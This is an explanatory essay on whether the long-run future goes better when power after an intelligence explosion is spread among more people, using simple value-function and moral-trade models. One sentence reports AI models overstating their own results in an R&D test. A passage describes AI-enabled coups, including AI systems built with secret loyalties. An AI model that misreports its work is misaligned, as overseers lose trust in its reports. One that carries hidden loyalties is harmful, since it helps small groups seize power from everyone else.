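# Distribution of power after an intelligence explosion and the long-run value of the future

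## What does it mean for many actors to hold power after an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, so capabilities rise very fast. If one happens and people keep control of the resulting systems, someone will decide what those systems do with the resources of Earth and perhaps, later, of space. Control could rest with one person, a few thousand owners and officials, or everyone alive. A small literature, mostly from 2025 and 2026, uses simple models to study whether the long-run future goes better when more people share that control.

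The case for expecting an intelligence explosion starts from the growth of research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort, which they measure as the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much, grows far faster. They estimate that models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year and that the computing hardware available to run them grows about 2.5-fold, so the population of AI workers can grow 25-fold a year. This adds little to total research effort while that population is small. But if AI effort came to equal human effort, a year later human effort would have grown by about 4% and AI effort 25-fold, making the total about 13 times as large (a calculation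 from their figures). Progress may not rise in proportion to effort, and the trends may not last until AI effort matches human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think it likely that advanced AI would bring a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

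By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work of AI research but setting little of its direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Part of the gain may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) noted, and the researchers still credited most core ideas to people. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a similar figure that Anthropic gave for its own work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first OpenAI release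 to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Outside tests show weaker performance. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two leading models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a human paper they had never seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gains, and both models overstated their results. This test covered only one task, and the companies have since released newer models, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that real work inside OpenAI and Google is falling further behind the well-known forecasts. The intelligence explosion therefore remains a hypothesis, and any claim about the distribution of power after it is conditional on its happening.

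### From one powerholder to billions

A powerholder is a person or other actor with a real say in how to use a share of post-transition resources, and N is the number of powerholders. Today N is large, though people's shares are very unequal. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections and puts the wealth of the three richest men at over $1 trillion. Yet more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns even 1%.

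Power stays spread out partly because large undertakings need many people. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Workers in such numbers can bargain, stall or refuse. AI workers might do none of these things, which would make a very small N possible.

The most direct way to concentrate power is a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought report, describes how a very small group, or a single person, could seize a state, even an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The leader of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt. A few people could also keep exclusive access to the capabilities most useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence. Forethought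 thinks leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup. Hadshar points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so a successful coup in one country might still leave its leaders far from ruling the world.

A country could also come to dominate through economic growth. On what Hadshar calls a naive view, the leading AI developer or its home country would end up with more than 99% of resources if it kept a monopoly on the best systems and grew faster than everyone else for long enough. For example, a country with a quarter of world output whose economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% would reach 99% of the total in a little under nine years. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would have to rise from 1:3 to 99:1, a factor of 297, and would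 grow by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94, each year. If the country grew by 30% a year instead, it would take about 25 years. These growth rates are invented for illustration, and Hadshar thinks several complications make the outcome less likely. Dominance by one country also wouldn't determine N, because, as Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* observes, power might gather among that country's citizens or only among its rulers.

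Wealth could concentrate even if nobody plots to seize power and no country dominates. Most people today live by selling their labour, and Forethought points out that capital is distributed far more unequally than labour. If machines do the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines. Political influence may follow wealth. Hadshar argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after citizens who work and pay taxes, and that this reason disappears if AI companies supply most of the revenue, even where elections continue. The number of powerholders left depends on how much wealth counts as power. Only thousands of people have very large fortunes, but an enormous number own a little capital through savings or a pension.

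Other forces could spread power more widely. An intelligence explosion might peter out, allowing those behind to catch up. Competition might give many actors comparable systems, and AI might make direct democracy more practical by helping to aggregate people's preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to encourage a wider spread of power before the explosion starts, for instance by distributing data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries. If that worked, and ownership or political control stayed broad, N would be in the billions.

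| N | How the world might get there | Who would have a say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A coup whose leader goes on to dominate the world | A dictator |
| Tens | A coup by several insiders, or a joint one by a company and a government | Executives, ministers, generals |
| Thousands | Automation with very concentrated ownership, or a dominant country under a narrow elite | Holders of great fortunes, senior officials |
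| Millions | Automation with wider ownership, or a dominant democracy | Owners of substantial capital, or the citizens of one country |
| Billions | Broad ownership and democratic control in most of the world | Most people alive |

The rows are orders of magnitude and rest on judgement. Nothing in them indicates how likely each outcome is.

### Number, shares, values and government

People who discuss the "distribution of power" often have several different things in mind, and the number of powerholders is only one of them.

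It also matters how equal the powerholders' shares are. Imagine 1,000 powerholders, one of whom controls 90% of all resources while the other 999 divide the rest equally. Economists who study market concentration convert unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal ones by squaring each share, adding up the squares and taking the reciprocal. The 999 small shares are about 0.0001 each, so the sum is 0.81 plus roughly 0.00001, and the reciprocal is about 1.23. By this measure the world has hardly more than one powerholder. But a hundredth of one percent of everything within reach would still be a vast amount, and somebody with an unusual and worthwhile project could do a great deal with it, so it is not obvious that the small holders should count for so little. The usual simplification is to give every powerholder an equal share.

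Moral diversity, or how much the powerholders' values differ, also matters. A million people who all want the same thing would steer the future much as one of them would alone. Forethought's models assume that powerholders differ from each other about as much as two randomly selected living humans, which Forethought calls a major limitation. People who seize power together would more likely be a close-knit group, perhaps employees of one laboratory, and the values of fifty colleagues may be no more diverse than those of a handful of strangers. Forethought guesses that the problem is milder when power passes to owners of capital generally. If so, N is most misleading when it is small, because it overstates the diversity within a junta.

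Whether powerholders share a government also matters. Ten thousand powerholders under one legal order can tax themselves for shared projects, enforce their bargains and restrain a member who threatens the rest, whereas ten thousand sovereign owners, each with a private army of machines, would have to negotiate all of that. But a world democracy with billions of voters could also adopt a single plan for all resources, while a few thousand independent owners could pursue thousands of different ones. Forethought warns that the value of moral diversity depends heavily on the governance regime, particularly on whether large numbers of actors can coordinate and whether one actor could do enormous damage alone.

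Real events would change several of these factors at once. A coup, for example, would typically produce few powerholders, with similar values, under one command. We therefore can't judge coups simply from a result about N that holds everything else fixed.

### Why space matters, and why early decisions might last

Almost all the resources at stake are beyond Earth. Our planet intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light (the area of a disc 6,371 km in radius divided by the surface area of a sphere 150 million km in radius is 6,371² / (4 × 150,000,000²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). The Sun is one of a hundred billion or more stars in the Milky Way, which is one of a great many galaxies.

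Space resources bear on the distribution of power partly because there are so many of them, and partly because most people do not seem to care much about what happens in distant galaxies. In an example from Forethought, powerholders auction space resources. Those who would be content with a flourishing human civilisation in the Milky Way bid up prices there and nearby, while everything further out stays cheap. A few people with far-reaching ambitions could then buy most of the universe without taking anything others much wanted. How much this matters morally depends on whether value keeps rising in proportion to resources or levels off.

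No settled legal framework currently divides up resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse list races to grab them among the dangers of the period and urge early work on a legal framework for property claims. A head start might be very valuable. Forethought's podcast mentions scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate on designs, and material already in space that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. A modest lead on Earth could therefore become a very large share of the resources in space.

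One reason to think early choices might last is the pace of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, with people no faster at thinking or consulting. They expect an intelligence explosion to force institutions built for a slower world to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Hadshar adds that concentrated power tends to reinforce itself, because those who hold it can use their advantage in AI to secure their regime. The Forethought collection *better futures* groups the ways early choices could persist under two headings, greater control over the future and less disruption. Neither guarantees that a particular division of power would last, but even a modest chance of permanence would make the first one unusually important.

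### The share of achievable value

For a given moral standard, let V be the value that a future realises, and V* the most that anyone could have achieved from the same starting point. A near-best future is one in which V/V* is high. The question is how the expected value of V/V* changes as the number of powerholders, N, rises from one to billions, given equal shares of power and some assumption about where the powerholders' values come from.

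By this demanding measure, a peaceful and prosperous world might score very low if a far better one had been possible. The score also depends on the moral view used to judge the future. Forethought's essay uses the view that its author would endorse on reflection, and assumes that this view is linear, so that twice the resources produce twice the value without limit. A reader with a different view may give the same future a very different score between zero and one, and may reach a different answer about N.

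Some strong reasons for sharing power do not depend on V/V*. Forethought calls extreme concentration of power unfair and notes that many ways of bringing it about, especially coups, are illegitimate. Hadshar writes that it would leave the vast majority of people with no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. These objections would apply even to a wise dictator who built the best possible future. One could define V so that an unjust world counts as less valuable, but the models leave out fairness and legitimacy.

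Forethought's models also omit the tendency of coups to select for bad rulers, which does affect V/V*. Forethought expects that including all these considerations would favour a broader distribution of power than the models do. So even if extra powerholders stop adding value beyond some number in a model, that is no argument for reducing powerholders to that number.

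## How does the shape of the value function change the answer?

In the simplest model, N powerholders each control an equal share of resources, use it as they like, and have no dealings with each other. Each independently has the same probability p of holding the right values, meaning those that are right by the moral standard used to judge the future. Resources held by powerholders with other values produce nothing of value. Let s be the share of resources held by powerholders with the right values, and let V(s) be the fraction of achievable value that this share produces, so that V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1. The model excludes moral trade, in which participants with different moral views make an exchange that improves the world according to each of their views. Moral trade could change the results, but excluding it isolates the effect of V.

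The share s equals p on average for any number of powerholders N, but its spread around p narrows as N grows. With one powerholder, s is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, whereas with a million, s is almost certainly very close to p. The shape of V determines whether a narrower spread is better.

If V is linear, the spread makes no difference and expected value is p for every N. If V is concave, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, so having more powerholders raises expected value. A guaranteed tenth of the resources is then better than a 10% chance of all of them, because the first tenth adds the most value. If V is convex, each further unit adds more than the one before, so the gamble is better and having more powerholders lowers expected value. The general rule is Jensen's inequality: the average of a concave function's values is never higher than the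 function's value at the average, and for a convex function it is never lower.

The table gives expected value for p = 0.1. To calculate each figure, we multiply the probability of each possible number of powerholders with the right values by V of their combined share of resources, then add the results. For example, with N = 5 and V = √s, the probability that exactly one powerholder has the right values is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33, and a fifth of the resources yields √0.2 = 0.45. This case contributes 0.33 × 0.45 = 0.15, and the cases with two or more bring the total to 0.20.

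| N | V = s (linear) | V = √s (concave) | V = s² (convex) | All value needs a 5% share | All value needs a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.011 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Very large | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 |

Expected value is p with one powerholder (N = 1) and approaches V(p) as N grows, so having very many powerholders is better than having one whenever V(p) is greater than p.

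Thresholds give the most erratic results. If all value needs a 20% share, five powerholders give the highest expected value, because one of them with the right values has enough. Ten powerholders would need two such people, and a hundred would need twenty, twice the expected number. If p were 0.3 instead of 0.1, expected value would approach 1 as N grew. The 5% column doesn't rise smoothly either. With 20 powerholders, one person suffices and expected value is 0.88, but with 21 it takes two and expected value drops to 0.64. These peaks come from the assumption of equal shares, so they aren't evidence for an ideal number of powerholders.

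The answer also depends on whether powerholders' values are independent. If the values of every pair of powerholders had a correlation of 0.1, the spread of s would never fall below its level with ten independent powerholders, however large N became. For V = s², expected value would then level off at 0.019 instead of 0.010.

The shape of V also depends on institutions. If each powerholder runs a separate region and the value of the regions adds up, V is linear. If the powerholders instead decide the use of all resources by majority vote, V has a threshold at one half, and with p = 0.1 a group of five has less than a 1% chance of containing a majority with the right values. If a good future needs two shared institutions, each with quality proportional to s, and a failure of either spoils the other, V would be s². The same moral view could therefore imply that many powerholders are better under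 one constitution and few are better under another.

### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

Some shapes are more plausible than others as accounts of what makes a future good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) classify moral views by how hard it is to do well by them. They score extinction at 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future scores 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a future near-best if it scores above 0.9 and mostly-great if it scores above 0.5. They call a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that view, say below 1%, when people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. On an "easygoing" view, such futures are likely. The scale assumes that any two futures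 can be compared. This is false on some moral views, and on those views the question about N may have no answer.

The classification begins with whether there is a limit to how valuable any possible world could be. Among unbounded views, Moorhouse and MacAskill take only linear ones seriously. The longer notes in *better futures* explain that they set convex views aside because such a view could justify a high risk of extinction for the chance of settling space slightly faster. They think unbounded views with diminishing returns combine most of the problems of linear views with most of those of bounded ones.

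Linear views are very demanding. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what was possible, assuming nobody else put the rest to very good use. Resources must also go to almost exactly the right thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a few uses would be far more valuable than nearly all the others. Their evidence is indirect, since none of it measures what an advanced civilisation might build. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are distributed this way, and in one preliminary survey over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They add that anyone unsure whether the best uses stand out this much should still expect, on average, that they do.

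In the benchmark, this second demand lowers p but leaves V a straight line. The essay gives many more reasons to think p is low. Even a rich, free and peaceful society could choose the wrong balance between the number of lives and their quality, or fill the future with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge also mattered. It could treat conscious software as property, or give it the vote and lose whatever was distinctively valuable about human control. If a powerholder had to get five independent questions right, with a 63% chance on each, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.63⁵, or about 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point with a model in which the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters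 of the others scores 0.034.

On a linear view of value, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion free and happy people and very little suffering. Such strange implications are one reason to want a bound on value. A bound seems to avoid them, but much depends on what it applies to.

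Suppose the concave value function applies to the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone can observe and may contain vast numbers of other civilisations. If so, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. For example, let value be the square root of all the goods in the universe (which has no upper bound but curves in the same way), and let other civilisations already supply a million times as much as humanity ever could. A tenth of humanity's resources would then add 0.10000002 of the value that all its resources could add, compared with 0.32 if humanity were alone. The advantage that the table's concave column shows for having many powerholders would almost disappear.

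The alternative is to put a bound on the difference that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If that bound is very high, the view is again nearly linear over the resources within reach. If it is low, the verdict depends on whether one subtracts bads from goods before applying the bound or applies the bound to each separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future containing 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads with a smaller, flawless future containing 5 units of goods. As an invented illustration, suppose that one unit is a common-sense utopia, that x units of goods are worth x/(1 + x), so that one unit gets halfway to the bound, and that bads count equally with a minus sign. If one subtracts the bads first, the larger future has 9 units left and scores 0.90, ahead of the flawless future's 0.83. If one applies the bound to goods and bads separately, the larger future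 scores 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, well below the flawless future's 0.83.

Summing goods and bads separately also makes a view fussy. A civilisation could fill every star system within reach with flourishing lives, and a single star system's worth of bads would still keep its score below 0.5. If bads weigh more than goods, or have no lower bound, even fewer bads would be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless think separate sums are more natural. Summing goods and bads together produces the only clearly easygoing view in their classification, but they find its implications odd. A million galaxies of goods cancelled out by a million galaxies of bads would score 0, and adding a common-sense utopia around one star would raise the score to 0.5. Without a lower bound, the view may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful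 one. Any view that bounds humanity's own contribution can reject an option that offers at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of total value.

With joint sums and a low bound, V rises steeply to a plateau, so a larger N helps until at least one powerholder is almost certain to have the right values. With separate sums, more powerholders still help produce goods, but each one may also bring bads. If each had an independent 1% chance of creating a star system's worth of bads, the chance of avoiding them altogether would be 37% with 100 powerholders and less than 0.01% with 1,000. The benchmark leaves out this risk because it treats resources held by people with the wrong values as merely wasted.

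Someone unsure which view is correct might average over several. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person equally confident in three views, one unbounded, one bounded only above and one bounded both above and below. She scales each view so that extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. If a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, the utopia's average score is about 0.53. But the choice of scale is arbitrary. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. With this scaling, the discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence to less than a billionth of its previous level, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. They favour scales that give unbounded views more influence over choices among good futures.

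In the benchmark, this dispute affects the size of the benefit from more powerholders but does not reverse it. Under a linear view, expected value does not depend on N, so any average of a linear and a concave view still favours a larger N. With half the weight on V = √s and half on V = s, expected value rises from 0.10 towards 0.21 as N grows. With only 1% on V = √s, it rises to just 0.102. This supports Forethought's remark that diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for moral diversity, although someone who puts nearly all the weight on linear value should expect little gain from this source.

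Moorhouse is less dismissive of modest standards than the essay might suggest. In replies to readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he describes a person who wants only her own part of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant, and calls views like hers "not totally doomed". He also warns against thinking of a future with a very low score as empty, since a world that achieved a hundred-thousandth of what was possible could still be far better than the present one. One reader of the series asks why anyone should aim at such a narrow target if they will probably miss it, rather than steadily improve society as it is now. That is a fair question about strategy, and someone persuaded by it might judge a distribution of power by its chance of producing a decent future. In the benchmark, that would amount to setting a low threshold, which favours many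 powerholders.

How likely people are to hit a narrow target also depends on whether they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. So p could be much higher than the narrowness of the target suggests if powerholders try to find out what is best and act on it.

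### What powerholders want and what the future is worth

V belongs to the moral standard. Powerholders have their own preferences about resources, and these may have a completely different shape. In Forethought's main model the standard is linear while most powerholders are easygoers, people who are soon satisfied, like the bidders in its auction example who wanted only the Milky Way and its surroundings. An easygoer gets almost nothing from another thousand galaxies. By the standard, those galaxies matter exactly as much as the first thousand. (Moorhouse and MacAskill's "easygoing" describes a moral standard, so an easygoer can live in a future that only a fussy standard would condemn.)

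It is easy to confuse the shape of people's preferences with the shape of the value function. Even if most people want no more than a pleasant life on one planet, it doesn't follow that value levels off after one planet, or that sharing power must raise expected value by Jensen's inequality. Nor does a linear correct moral view imply that powerholders will compete for every star. In the benchmark, preferences only determine whether a powerholder counts as having the right values. Once people can trade, preferences also determine what they would give up for little in return and which shared goods they would contribute to.

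Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue for spreading power on the basis of people's preferences. Most people, they suggest, would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Since nobody knows who will gain the most power when superintelligent AI arrives, people with such preferences have good reason to agree in advance that everyone will keep some. The argument works even if the correct moral view is linear, because it concerns what people want for themselves. The shape of these personal preferences affects the moral value function only if satisfying preferences counts as valuable. If V is the sum of everyone's satisfaction, people have similar tastes, and returns diminish for each person, then equal shares produce the highest total. N then matters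 as the number of people who benefit, whatever their moral views.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss "resource-satiable" values, which limited resources can satisfy almost completely. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. At the 2018 population, that economy would have to be 50 to 75 times the size of the 2017 one, which is about six doublings. They also describe a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and slightly about animals. In a poor society she allows factory farming. As society grows richer, the price of ending it becomes trivial to her, and eventually any concern for animals above zero is enough for her to act. They argue that when resources are very abundant, raising the average level of altruism matters less than making sure it isn't zero.

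A resource-satiable value has a threshold close to zero, so in the benchmark its chance of success is the chance that at least one powerholder holds it, 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, 44 powerholders bring that chance to 99%. But a single ruler with a hundred mild concerns might satisfy as many values as a hundred powerholders with one concern each. Bostrom and colleagues note that the outcome they hope for could come from many actors with different values or from one extremely powerful actor who is a little generous towards all of those values. A larger N protects against the risk that a single ruler lacks some of them.

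Bostrom and colleagues partly account for the argument's limits by restricting it to values that nobody directly opposes. A small share of resources is enough for someone who wants a nature reserve, but wealth alone can't end animal farming everywhere if other powerholders insist on farming in their own territory. And if the correct view values resources linearly, giving it 0.1% of them secures only 0.1% of the achievable value.

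### Could small differences in values cost nearly everything?

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, explores an argument that would push p close to zero. It starts from the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of AI, that human value is fragile. On this view, a future shaped by an AI with nearly human goals could still be worthless. A powerful AI with most human values but no sense of boredom, for example, might repeat one ideal experience forever.

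The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith finds is called "extremal Goodhart". Suppose that two value functions largely agree about ordinary choices. Maximising one of them across everything physically possible means searching a vastly larger range of outcomes, where the two may no longer agree. The outcome that scores highest on one function might then score no better on the other than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith stresses that this is not a proof, since it leaves much unsaid about when and why the agreement fails.

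The argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse endless repetition of the best experiences, or perfect lives inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky counts among the ways to lose nearly all value. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness agree on most everyday questions with those who want only to minimise suffering, but given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even people who all want to maximise happiness might, after much reflection, disagree slightly about which kind is best. Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning implies that no one can trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, whose values might have changed slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion, but he thinks the premises lead towards it unless something else moderates them.

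In the benchmark, the argument does not generally support dictatorship. With linear value and p near zero, giving power to one stranger is as bad as giving it to a billion, so only someone who expects to be the dictator has a reason to want one. But the argument also weakens the case for giving power to many people. If p were one in a trillion and all eight billion people alive held power, the chance that even one of them had the right values would be below 1%. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a world of AI systems with many different values, where adding more systems helps little if the right values are very rare and nobody is good at aiming for them.

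The researcher Katja Grace replies that Yudkowsky's examples remove an entire component of human value. Grace observes that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but machine-learning systems trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. If people's values differ mainly in proportion and emphasis, as faces do, the losses could be much smaller.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create futures far better than paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal, and that even a universe of repetitive bliss would be worth a lot by comparison. That undermines the benchmark's assumption that resources in the wrong hands produce nothing. If they instead produce 30% as much as in the right hands, then with p = 0.1 and linear value, expected value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 for every N. With V as the square root of that quality-weighted total, one powerholder yields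 0.1 + 0.9 × √0.3 = 0.59 on average, and very many yield √0.37 = 0.61. Spreading power therefore adds about 3% to expected value under V = √s, whereas it more than tripled it in the original benchmark. So if human values differ only moderately, the future is likely to be better and the number of powerholders matters less.

Other replies depend on how people would change. Reflection might make their values converge, or their selfish desires might become so easy to satisfy that impartial concerns guided their choices instead. Carlsmith calls such hopes convenient empirical hypotheses that still need defending. He adds that if easily satisfied desires solve the problem for humans, one could ask whether AI systems might have such desires too.

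A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that if the argument were right, and adding people with different values were bad for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for them too. Yet few people would expect to live better in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. The comparison works for an economy in which additional people produce goods and ideas that benefit everyone. It is weaker for a fixed stock of galaxies, where, if value is linear in resources and there is no trade, another person's share is a loss to the rest.

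Carlsmith suggests worrying less about finding values safe enough for unlimited power and more about the balance of power. People have never shared a single value function, and they live together partly because laws and rivals stop anyone from becoming a dictator. But he doesn't think plurality is enough. A world divided among many actors who each wanted a different kind of office supply would contain very little of value, even without a dictator, so he concludes that those who want something good need at least enough power to protect it.

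## When can a few well-motivated actors secure most of the value?

In the benchmark, which ruled out dealings between powerholders, N made no difference under linear value. N does matter if powerholders can trade. If most of them care little about most of the universe, the few who care a great deal could get it from them in exchange for little, so it becomes important to have at least one such person among the powerholders.

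Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) explains the idea with an example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to poverty charities. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone. But Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth giving up meat, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

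Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He calls it pure moral trade when both parties think it makes the world better. His definition also covers mixed cases, such as a vegetarian paying a stranger to stop eating meat, where the stranger gains only money. The *Moral trade* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines the term more narrowly, requiring an outcome that everyone involved considers better. Mixed cases matter here because someone who sells a distant galaxy may want only a nicer home in return.

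Even opponents can trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if both are somewhat overconfident. If each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each thinks the two gifts together would do as much good as $500 to their own side. Both should still prefer the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

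Whether a deal is possible depends on the available options and on what would happen without a deal. Ord plots each option on a graph whose two axes show its value according to each party's moral view. A voluntary deal has to improve on the default for both. Suppose two people have linear values and want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes. One can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it, so no division is better for both than the one they start with. But if one of them needs only a single galaxy, they can divide the galaxies so that both get almost everything they want.

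Moral trade is rare today, and Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. In his example, Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his vegetarian diet, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Inspections, penalties and money held in escrow can help with compliance, but a contract can't establish what someone would otherwise have done. Selling a galaxy outright should cause fewer of these problems, since the buyer gets control of it. Paying another powerholder to treat the digital minds in her own territory well would raise both, because the buyer would have to believe that she is doing so and that she wouldn't have done it unpaid.

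### Sharing out the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies moral trade to space. Suppose most people have common-sense moral views, on which a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way achieves most of the possible value, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could use the about 20 billion other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, and the utilitarians might achieve this through trade even if they began with very little power.

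People could also exploit differences other than location. Some groups might need rocky planets in habitable zones, while others could use any matter. Some might want resources soon, perhaps to benefit people already alive, while others would be content to wait. Groups could also disagree about risk, for instance over claims to galaxies that aliens might already have settled. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build a society of beings with plenty of both, which Forethought calls a hybrid good.

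Such trade could produce a near-best future only if several conditions hold. Someone with the right values must have enough power to take part and want to spend most of it on doing good. Other powerholders' values must be compatible enough with hers. The parties must be able to find good deals and enforce them. Forethought is optimistic about this, because superintelligent assistants could search for deals with very little effort and make contracts unbreakable. The political system must also let minorities use what they buy. In his summary of the same essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Will MacAskill worries that a majority might ban the best goods. He compares this to the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which arguably outlaws the best goods money can buy from a hedonist's perspective. Finally, the parties must not carry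 out threats that destroy much of the value.

How demanding these conditions are depends on which moral view is correct. Other powerholders could satisfy an undemanding view by giving up little, but satisfying a linear view takes nearly all resources, which others will part with only if they don't want them. Forethought concludes that if people can prevent destructive threats, linear views are the only ones in its classification for which trade would probably fail to produce a mostly-great future.

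Ord points out that moral trade could also make the world worse by the standards of people outside the deal, or of a correct moral view that no one holds. He thinks this is unlikely to happen systematically, because people's views probably cluster around the truth. That is less reassuring if the best uses of resources are a very narrow target, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, since people whose views are close to the truth could still miss it.

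### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* turns the galaxy example into a simple model, which it credits to MacAskill. The model has three types of powerholder. Bodhisattvas have the right values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings. Rivals also have linear preferences, but for something incompatible with what bodhisattvas want. Easygoers, such as those who care only about a good civilisation in the Milky Way, are satisfied with limited resources. Each powerholder independently has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, and is otherwise an easygoer.

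Even rivals who aren't wicked might want to keep space untouched, fill it with human-like minds, or make copies of themselves. Others might agree with the bodhisattvas that flourishing is what matters but disagree about what it involves.

Suppose an auction allocates the resources of space after the intelligence explosion. There are 10,000 powerholders, each with an equal claim to the Milky Way and to about two million of the other 20 billion galaxies. If one is a bodhisattva and the rest are easygoers, she can offer her share of the Milky Way for their distant claims. They hardly value those claims and compete with each other to sell, so she ends up with nearly everything outside the Milky Way. If there is also a rival with the same budget, the two bid against each other and each gets half of those distant resources. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals have the same average wealth, the bodhisattvas'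 share is B/(R + B). The correct view is linear in resources, so this is also the fraction of achievable value realised.

Averaging over the possible values of B and R gives a formula for expected value. (The formula and the figures that follow are calculations from the model's assumptions.) The probability that there are no bodhisattvas or rivals at all is (1 − p − q)^N. In that case the model assumes that distant galaxies produce nothing of value. Otherwise, each person who wants the distant galaxies has a p/(p + q) chance of being a bodhisattva, so that is also the bodhisattvas' average share, however many bidders there are. Therefore:

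Expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

Forethought illustrates the model with p and q both equal to 1 in 10,000. The table shows the results and the chance of a near-best future (one above 90%).

| N | Chance of no bodhisattva or rival | Expected value | Chance of a near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|
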